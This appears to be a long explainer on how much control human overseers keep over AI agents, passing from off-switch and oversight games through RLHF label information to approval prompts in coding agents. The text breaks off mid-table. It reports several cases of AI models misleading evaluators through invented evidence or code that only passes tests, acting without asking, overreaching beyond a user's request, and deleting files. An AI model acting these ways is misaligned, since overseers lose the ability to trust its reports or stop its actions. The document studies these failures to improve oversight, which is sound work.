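In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

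| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the human allows it. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, the human still refuses on version 1.0 and allows on version 2.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other plan does better under these rules, so it is best for the assistant to bypass the human half the time, even though they share a goal and the human makes no mistakes.

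A one-bit message about the type of code would solve this. The human could then refuse in both bad cases, the average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always waiting is among the best plans if the machine can pass on everything it observes. Partial improvements can have the opposite effect. In some games, the machine waits less under the best joint plan when the human is better informed, and in others, one extra message changes the machine's behavior from always waiting to almost never waiting. The examples are constructed, and the paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice, but they are a reason not to assume that a slightly longer summary in an approval prompt will make it worthwhile for an agent to ask more often.

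### When the agent decides whether to ask

Garber and colleagues assume a single decision and no penalty for using human attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a long series of decisions in which using human attention carries a penalty. At each step the agent chooses to "play" (act) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can correct the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. In the other three combinations the action goes ahead, so a human who chooses to oversee still can't stop an agent that doesn't ask.

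Their main theorem is that if an agent benefits from switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch can't make the human worse off. It needs two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which each player's long-run value V splits into a shared part Φ and a private part that the player's own choices can't affect:

V_agent = Φ + U_agent(human's policy)

V_human = Φ + U_human(agent's policy)

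The second, the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's private part doesn't fall when the agent acts instead of asking. This rules out a human who benefits from being asked for its own sake. The proof is that switching from asking to acting leaves U_agent unchanged, so if the agent doesn't lose by switching, Φ can't have fallen. U_human can't have fallen either, so the human's total hasn't fallen.

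The theorem's result depends mostly on these conditions. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, so the agent's gain is by definition the human's gain. The theorem also holds the human's policy fixed. If the human always trusts the agent, asking changes nothing, so acting can be disastrous even though it is no worse than asking.

Overman and Bayati also relax the conditions. If each player's reward includes a private part of up to κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) from such a switch, where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the limit is 40, which is a weak guarantee given that the penalty for a safety violation in their gridworld experiment is 50.

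A second experiment trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on scenarios such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate when they share a reward that penalises harm and needless questions, but not that a person would do as well in the human's role.

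Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that detects a danger but doesn't ask its operator before acting. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Grabbing an item at high speed is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the sensor data and puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%, so the grab looks worth +49 on average and the operator would allow it if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change the decision, so the robot goes ahead. If both sides had agreed that the robot asks only when it detects a danger, the request itself would have been enough reason to stop, but an agent that asks about every command can't signal danger this way.

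### The floor at the status quo

A veto does keep reviewers from ending up worse off than under the status quo, provided they understand the proposals and can refuse them without penalty. In the first example, moving to 6 left the reviewer no better or worse off.

Refusing usually has some downside for the reviewer, if only a delay, and that lowers the floor. If refusing adds 1 to the reviewer's loss, the proposer can get 7 accepted, which leaves the reviewer with a loss of 4 instead of 3. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) includes the same effect in its model of international bodies whose members can each block a decision. It also notes that disagreement doesn't always leave existing arrangements unchanged.

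The floor does not protect against omissions. If the agent never suggests testing the backup, the programmer has nothing to refuse. A related weakness appears in international bodies, where a veto protects existing arrangements better than it creates new ones. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's sample of 366 papers submitted to Antarctic Treaty meetings since 1991, 80% of proposals to revise an existing arrangement led to an adopted measure at the same meeting, compared with 38% of proposals for a new one. New proposals may also be harder to agree on for other reasons, so the veto may not explain the whole gap.

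The floor also fails if the agent takes an irreversible step before the prompt appears, which can happen without bad intent if it runs commands in an unlucky order. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback and the proposer can't change it, but an agent with access to the database can. Suppose the agent deletes the old copy before asking for approval, and this moves the status quo from 0 to −4. Refusing now leaves the reviewer with a loss of 7, the same as the loss at 10, so the reviewer accepts 10, the proposer's ideal.

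Harm can also build up over many acceptable proposals. If each of 300 approved commands makes the monthly billing run take 1% longer, too small a change for anyone to refuse the command, the run ends up taking almost twenty times as long. When several people share the veto, harm can build up even if nobody overlooks anything, for example when three reviewers decide by majority and each version they approve replaces the one before.

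| Reviewer | Ranking of versions, best first |
| --- | --- |
| First | B, A, D, C |
| Second | C, B, A, D |
| Third | A, D, C, B |

An agent proposes replacing version A of the software with B, then B with C, then C with D. Three reviewers approve each change by two votes to one, yet all three prefer A to D. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that a proposer with several rounds can reach the same outcome even when voters anticipate the later proposals. A final vote between D and A would restore A unanimously, provided that someone had kept a copy.

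## What a model learns from sparse human labels

Unlike a veto, a training label also affects what the model does later. How much a model learns from a few labels depends on how complicated the goal is and on whether the labeler could see the difference that mattered.

### From comparisons to a policy

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a number, called the reward, for what it does, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The rule the model uses to choose its actions is called its policy. Nobody can score millions of attempts by hand, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict a person's judgements and score the attempts.

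Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method on simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and training adjusts it to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the result, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
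3. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the answers so far.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies chess ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores three points higher, 95%. Pass/fail marks work in much the same way, but the reward model predicts the chance that a person would pass a single output. If a program can check the answer, the program's mark can be used directly as the reward.

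A reward model scores any output, including kinds that nobody has judged. If training goes on too long, the policy can learn to produce nonsense that scores highly, so developers subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts from its earlier behaviour, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Collecting new labels during training also helps. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

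### 900 comparisons for a backflip

The best-known result in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons of its behavior. The post counts these as about 900 bits of feedback. The comparisons took less than an hour of human time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

So few bits were enough because the labels only had to convey the goal. The robot learned how to move its joints by trial and error in the simulator. A backflip is also, as OpenAI put it, "simple to judge but challenging to specify", since anyone can see within two seconds whether the robot flipped. OpenAI's researchers did specify it by hand, in a reward function that took two hours to write and was only about six lines long, but the resulting flip was less elegant than the one learned from labels.

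The number of labels also depends on what the reward model can represent. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), the 2017 method managed only one backflip in eight seconds after 350 labels. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports repeated double backflips from 300, using a reward model that takes the robot's recent history into account. A reward model that scored each instant separately failed at this task, because it couldn't count rotations. (Different people gave the labels in each case, so the counts are only roughly comparable.)

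The method failed when the clips didn't show what the labelers needed to see. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the labelers to judge. Collecting more labels without the lines would probably not have helped.

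### The capacity of a noisy label

The figure of 900 bits assumes that every answer is right. If a yes-or-no label is wrong with probability p, whichever answer is the right one, its capacity is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Share of labels that are wrong | Bits per label | Labels needed to carry 100 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.71 | 140 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 190 |
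| 27% | 0.16 | 630 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 14,000 |

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random one time in ten. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so 5% of all answers are wrong, and 900 comparisons carry at most 640 bits. At an error rate of 27%, they would carry about 140. When the error rate is near 50%, the information per comparison is roughly proportional to the square of the rate's distance from 50%, so labels only slightly better than chance carry very little information.

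This formula treats errors as random. Extra labels can average out random errors, but not a mistake that most labellers share. For OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), people gave 60,000 labels on summaries. They tended to prefer sentences copied from the original text, so the model learned to copy. In OpenAI's later *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labellers preferred longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed. Even so, a model trained on these labels beat one nine times its size that had learned only from examples.

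### One bit after a million tokens

A label can also be sparse relative to the computing power used to obtain it. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares the two main stages of training a language model. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text and sees the right answer after every prediction. A token chosen from tens of thousands of possibilities could carry up to 16 bits of information, but most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

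In reinforcement learning on pass/fail tasks, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a mark worth at most one bit. Ord guesses that tasks that take a person an hour or two would require a million tokens, in which case the model receives about three million times less information per token than in pre-training. The mark carries a full bit only when the pass rate is 50%, because a more predictable mark, like a predictable approval click, carries less information. Ord is writing about tasks checked by a program, but a person who gives a single verdict on a long agent run provides no more information.

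Ord also gives the main reply to this argument, that some bits are worth more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever does. The backflip is an extreme case, since 900 bits determined what the robot learned from 70 hours of experience. Marks for partial success could add information too, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of it. He guesses that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it trains on without broadening its abilities much. His example is a system that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child.

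### Differences that are small and differences that are hidden

When people split evenly between two outputs, the Bradley–Terry model concludes that the two are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that the people may simply have missed the difference. Xing's model of a comparison is

ℓ = η + βΔ

Δ is how much better one output is than another, by the standard the person would apply after considering everything relevant. β is an attention multiplier, which is zero if that difference doesn't affect the choice. η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. ℓ is the log odds of choosing the first output, so the probability of choosing it is σ(ℓ).

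Suppose two versions of the billing change differ only in how clearly they name things, and the reviewer sees this at once, so Δ = 0.2 and β = 1. In another pair, one version charges some customers twice, but the reviewer seldom reads far enough to notice, so Δ = 4 and β = 0.05. With no default, ℓ is 0.2 for both pairs, and reviewers pick the better version 55% of the time. Their choices are close to chance in the first pair because the versions are about equally good, and in the second because reviewers usually miss the difference. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns the same reward difference for both pairs, so it scores charging customers twice as no worse than a badly chosen name.

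If β and η are both zero, the label reveals no more about the outputs than the dice roller's clicks did about the commands.

The labels alone can't show which case applies. For any scores a developer assigns to the outputs, some set of defaults η reproduces the votes exactly, so neither more votes nor a larger reward model can identify the right case. Other measurements, such as response time, might help. Xing analysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and by how much, but almost nothing about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took an average of 2.2 seconds over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest differences. Judging angles is much simpler than judging code, but the time a programmer takes to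 choose may still be worth recording.

### Fewer labels, more time on each

Xing also derives how many labels it takes to find out which output is better. Suppose Δ is either δ or −δ, there is no default, and β is known. To keep the chance of picking the wrong output at or below α, the number of labels n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

As in the capacity formula, the square appears because labels close to an even split carry very little information. For the double-charging pair, βδ is 0.2, so reducing the chance of error to 5% takes at least 81 labels. If reviewers are half as attentive, it takes at least 324.

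Spending more attention on each label can therefore yield more information than collecting more labels. If β grew in proportion to the time spent, ten labels of ten minutes each would carry ten times as much information as a hundred labels of one minute, as long as attention stayed low. β may not grow this way in practice, and Xing leaves the question to future experiments. Shlegeris makes a similar suggestion for a different reason in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. If larger models learn more from each label, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each.

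### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank outputs wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People easily see the difference between B and C, but they find A hard to tell from either. The votes below use one of Xing's settings.

| Pair | True difference Δ | Attention β | Log odds ℓ | Votes for the better item |
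| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

Single scores can't reproduce these votes. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2.0, A should lead C by 2.4, but the votes show a lead of only 0.4. The reward model can therefore only approximate the votes. If people see each pair equally often, the best fit gives C a score of 0, A about 0.98 and B about 1.11. B ranks above A, even though A leads B in the votes, because B's lead over C is so large.

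Collecting more votes in the same way won't change this, since the percentages are already exact, but changing how often people see each pair can. If people compare A with B twice as often as they compare the other pairs, the best fit puts A first again. The learned ranking therefore depends partly on how the developer chose the comparisons.

The problem disappears if attention is the same for every pair, because the scores are then the true values multiplied by β. Xing's general test is to add up the log odds around a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores can fit the votes exactly only if every loop adds up to zero.

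Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After ties and rarely compared pairs were removed, the data had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the voting pattern unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008).

This is evidence against a single score for each model, but only weak evidence about attention. The votes combine many people and many questions, and majorities can form loops even when each voter is consistent, as in the example of the three reviewers and their software versions. The excess was largest for coding questions, which fits the attention explanation, but Xing found none for mathematics, which is also hard to check. The result weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. The misfit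 was also small, at about 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for noise. A single score ranks chatbots by overall popularity nearly as well as the votes allow. The double-charging case is more worrying, and popularity votes are unlikely to reveal it.

### Training against hurried evaluators

Reinforcement learning can make differences harder to see, because it rewards any output the evaluator accepts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used two models of about 7 billion parameters each, small even for 2024. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

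People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes each time, although just reading the passage would take about 15 minutes at Brysbaert's speed. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each time and could run their own tests.

The training reward came from reward models and tests, not from these evaluators. The question-answering task used two reward models, one trained on earlier human judgements of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule after a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

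| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluator errors before training | Evaluator errors after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, earlier judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. By the formula 1 − H(p), a judgement of a program carried about 0.10 bits before training and 0.005 bits after, roughly a twentieth as much. This comparison is rough because the formula assumes that wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally likely. In the first row, the formula gives a slightly higher capacity after training, since anyone who knew that the judgements were usually wrong could reverse them, but training that treats them as correct would push the model in the wrong direction.

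The trained question-answering model invented evidence or quoted it selectively. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that could pass the evaluators' tests even when it was partly wrong.

The experiment had no group without a time limit, so it can't measure the benefit of longer reviews. Hurried labels can't be the whole explanation, because the people who made the earlier judgements had no time limit, and evaluators still made more errors once the model had been trained using their judgements. Much stronger models might get more answers right and have less to gain from misleading people, but their remaining mistakes could be harder to spot.

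*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure with an AI evaluator instead of a person. The reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, as the model learned to persuade the evaluator by using empty phrases or repeating its final answer. Including the true answer for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

### Which items to label

If reliable labels are scarce, it matters which examples people label. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing clips at random.

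*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose which states to label in small simulated worlds, where a state is a situation such as a position on a map. The learner has a fixed record of past actions without rewards, can ask for the reward in only a limited number of states, and counts every unlabelled reward as zero. In a world with a cliff, the average score was −1,275 when a random 30% of the states were labelled, and −93 when the same number were chosen from states the current policy tends to visit. Random choice worked better in a world of two rooms joined by a narrow passage. With half the states labelled, it led to a score of 0.7 out of 1, compared with 0.2 for labelling states the policy visits, because those states seldom include the passage.

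Chaudhari and colleagues also searched for the best possible sets of labels. These sets included states along good routes, nearby states from which the agent could recover after a slip, and, early on, traps. An unlabeled trap counts as zero, so it looks no worse than empty floor.

In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026), the learner keeps its labels and fits a reward model to them. It chooses which states to label by multiplying the reward model's uncertainty about a state by how likely that state is to lead to others that currently look valuable. Uncertainty alone can waste labels on states that no good policy would visit, and apparent value alone relies on estimates that may be wrong.

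In a small test with 48 states, the rule needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the score possible with full labelling, while random choice needed 132. In four larger tasks, it needed labels for 0.15% to 3.17% of the states, and the best rival method in each task needed 1.6 to 4.3 times as many. In the largest maze, 0.15% is still about 6,000 labels.

In both studies, the simulator supplied the exact reward every time, so the results show what good selection can do when every label is right. If people can't see the double charge, sending them that item more often still produces labels close to an even split. Xing points out that choosing queries well can't make up for a lack of attention when it doesn't change how much attention people give.

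### Outputs too long to judge whole

Another approach is to have people judge shorter outputs. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people give reliable feedback only on outputs below a certain length. In their example, one policy chooses the arguments for an essay, and others write each argument out in full. A person can judge the outline or a single written argument, but not the whole essay.

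In the billing change, the 10,000 lines might consist of 100 functions of 100 lines each, so the programmer would never have to judge more than 100 lines or a list of 100 functions at a time. The method makes each judgement smaller but doesn't reduce the total amount of reading.

Yan and Lipton prove that if people give each piece a numerical score, those scores are enough to train both levels. The losses from imperfect pieces add up rather than multiply. The proof requires a large bonus for pieces that achieve their assigned goal, so that the next piece starts where the outline expects. It also assumes someone already knows a good way to divide the task.

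Comparing pieces of an essay may not be enough, because it can show which of two versions of an argument is better but not whether the essay should include that argument rather than a different one. People would then have to compare outlines as well.

One way to judge an outline is to ask how good the essay would be if the model wrote out every argument perfectly. This is easier to answer, but it favours outlines that the model can't yet carry out. With this method, the error from the essay's pieces shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of labels on them, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. The other way is to ask how good the essay would be given how well the model writes now. Halving the same error this way takes only four times as many labels, but the overseer has to keep track of what the model can do as it improves.

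## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

An overseer who answers an approval prompt usually decides whether one command runs. Over a long series of prompts, the overseer's control depends on what each prompt shows and how closely they read it.

### From command to answer

Suppose the billing agent generates the command `python3 migrate.py` to run a script it has written for copying invoices into the new database. The model only proposes the command. The software around the model, called the harness, decides whether to run the command, refuse it or ask the programmer.

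Claude Code's harness starts with hooks, which are checks that a user or company has programmed in advance. A hook can refuse the command outright. If a hook allows it, the user's standing rules to deny or ask still apply, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. If no rule settles the matter, the harness goes by the type of action. In the table on Anthropic's documentation page *Configure permissions*, reading and searching files need no approval, but running a shell command or changing a file does. (Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans have used an automated check instead of most prompts, though users can switch back.)

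Other agents require approval for different actions. OpenAI describes an "on-request" policy for its coding agent Codex. Under this policy, the agent works inside a sandbox, which restricts what its commands can reach, and asks for approval only when it needs to go outside the sandbox. If `migrate.py` stays inside, Codex runs it without asking.

When a prompt does appear, it usually shows the command but not what the command will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt contained a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Anyone who approves `python3 migrate.py` approves everything in the script, though the prompt may show none of it.

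The programmer can then answer in several ways. "Yes" allows the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule. In Claude Code, the rule for a shell command is permanent in that project folder, while permission to edit files lasts until the session ends. A saved rule can cover much more than the request that prompted it. In the Codex example, the user could stop all further prompts for `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place, although the task concerned a single word. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

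"No" refuses the command only this time. To refuse a type of command permanently, the user writes a deny rule in the settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules block commands in every mode, including the one that bypasses prompts. Choosing among "yes", "yes, and don't ask again" and "no" conveys at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. Claude Code also lets the user attach a comment to a yes or a no, which can convey far more information.

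If the programmer approves a command, it runs with the programmer's privileges, and the harness returns the output to the model, which proposes the next step. When the programmer refuses, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. This helps if the programmer objected to the method, but not if they objected to the goal. A developer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. The developer couldn't tell whether its new approach was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate answers for "not this command" and "not this approach".

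### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post on the change of default. By the entropy formula, a user's decision on a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits of information, about five times as much as a decision on a command.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. But users who read every command could also approve a long run of them, since, as the company acknowledges, most commands are probably safe. A plan contains choices that the user may want to make differently, and a user who rejects one may only be asking for a revision.

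People's choice of settings is stronger evidence that they want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. 5% had rules that allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. Anthropic regards these as practically the same, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start any other program. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

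If the billing programmer had a rule for Python, the prompt for `migrate.py` would never appear. The 97% figure therefore describes only the commands that still reach a person. The overseer is never asked about the others, and so provides no information about those individual commands.

### One planted command

To measure what reviewers miss, an experimenter has to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

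Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The catch rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

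Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people may read more carefully when a mistake could delete their own files. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the prompt's text showed the danger, which a script like `migrate.py` would hide. Both of these should have made the command easier to catch. The catch rate in everyday work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

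### The information in a routine approval

The post gives no figure for how often the testers refused safe commands, which is the other number needed to work out how much a click reveals. The 3% refusal rate from everyday use can stand in for it. Suppose also that 1% of commands are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, the reviewer's answers would then look like this:

| | Dangerous commands | Safe commands |
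| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 14 | 297 |
| Approved | 86 | 9,603 |

The reviewer refuses about 3.1% of all commands, so the mutual information between the click and the danger is

I = H(0.031) − [0.01 × H(0.136) + 0.99 × H(0.03)] ≈ 0.1997 − 0.1982 = 0.0015 bits

Each click has an entropy of 0.2 bits, but less than a hundredth of that is information about whether the command is dangerous. A refusal raises the probability of danger from 1% to 4.4%, and an approval lowers it from 1% to 0.9%. All 300 of the billing programmer's clicks would provide less than half a bit about danger. A flawless reviewer's clicks would provide 0.08 bits each, more than 50 times as much as the programmer's. If the programmer caught only 5% of dangerous commands and still refused 3% of safe ones, each click would provide only about 0.00008 bits.

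The figure of 0.0015 bits is only an illustration, because the 1% is an assumption and the other two rates come from different groups of people. If one command in ten were dangerous, each click would still carry only 0.013 bits. The remaining entropy isn't necessarily noise, because a programmer may refuse a safe command for a good reason, such as preferring a different library.

### An experiment with everyday tasks

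People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and follow-up tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. For example, the agent offered to buy a $25 lounge pass, read recent bank transactions and announce publicly that the user was travelling.

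Yan compared three designs. In one, participants approved or denied every action. In another, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. In the third, participants set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach blocked overall |
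| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Automated review first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The rules did worst, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to a prompt. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw in those prompts. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". That choice was reasonable because they didn't know what would come up that day, but it gave them no protection in advance.

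Yan's analysis can't identify why this group approved more. The most cautious people may have written "never" rules and so dropped out of the comparison, but that can't explain the whole difference. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 participants got a prompt and 19 approved. Even if the other four would all have refused, 54% of the group would have approved, compared with 32% of the people asked to approve each action. The difference between the rules and action-by-action approval remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rules and automated review did not.

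Automated review has a different weakness, which is that it saved each participant eight prompts but didn't make them better at judging the rest. The model forwarded all seven overreach actions and only three necessary ones to participants, so they should have refused seven of the ten prompts they saw. They still approved nearly half of the overreach.

### Why Yan's participants caught more

Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. The 18 decisions took under two and a half minutes of a study that lasted about 11, so there was little time for attention to fade. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved, so participants didn't have to interpret shell commands. Before starting, they had also answered questions about which actions of this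 sort they would want an assistant to take. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants who read the first few prompts soon learned that some actions should be refused.

The studies also count different things as failures. Approving a clearly dangerous command is almost always a mistake, but some overreach is welcome. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action allowed it, probably because they found it useful. Excluding that action, the same group blocked 68% of the overreach.

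The gap is much wider in bits than in catch rates. Reviewers who checked every action also refused about 6% of the necessary ones, so each of their answers carried about 0.26 bits about whether an action was overreach, more than 150 times as much as the routine click. Most of this difference is due to how common overreach was. If only 1% of actions had been overreach, each answer from the same reviewers would have carried about 0.015 bits, ten times as much as the routine click. Even this lower figure assumes the reviewers would have stayed just as alert through a hundred harmless prompts for every bad one, which is doubtful given the decline among Anthropic's testers.

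### Developers' own accounts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and the sample came partly from online communities for people interested in AI agents, so the true share who read carefully may well be lower.

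About 77% of the developers surveyed check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 64% look harder at requests they didn't expect. This is sensible as long as the type of request shows the danger. It would help the billing programmer notice a command that openly deletes a folder, but `python3 migrate.py` looks routine even if line 40 of the script deletes the same folder.

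Time pressure makes careful reading harder. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. Another found it exhausting to read and decide on each request. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a history of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than what the user wants. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore repeat an overseer's careless decisions.

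Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused files, or could have done so, between February 2024 and March 2026. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, a setting had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't told the user enough to make an informed decision (some reports fall into both groups). One user switched off an agent's delete protection so that it could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

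Among the reports that showed whether the damage was reversible, 40% involved some permanent loss. The reports can't show how often review fails, because people rarely post about bad commands they noticed and refused. User inattention explains only part of the problem, since even a user who read every word of some of these prompts would not have learned what the command would do.

### Prompts that state consequences

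One remedy is to change what the approval prompt shows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, start from an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file could tell that the request breaks the user's instruction.

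They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Everyone answered 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The last column below is the mutual information between the answer and whether the request was a violation, calculated from the approval rates.

| What the prompt shows | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Bits per answer |
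| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.13 |
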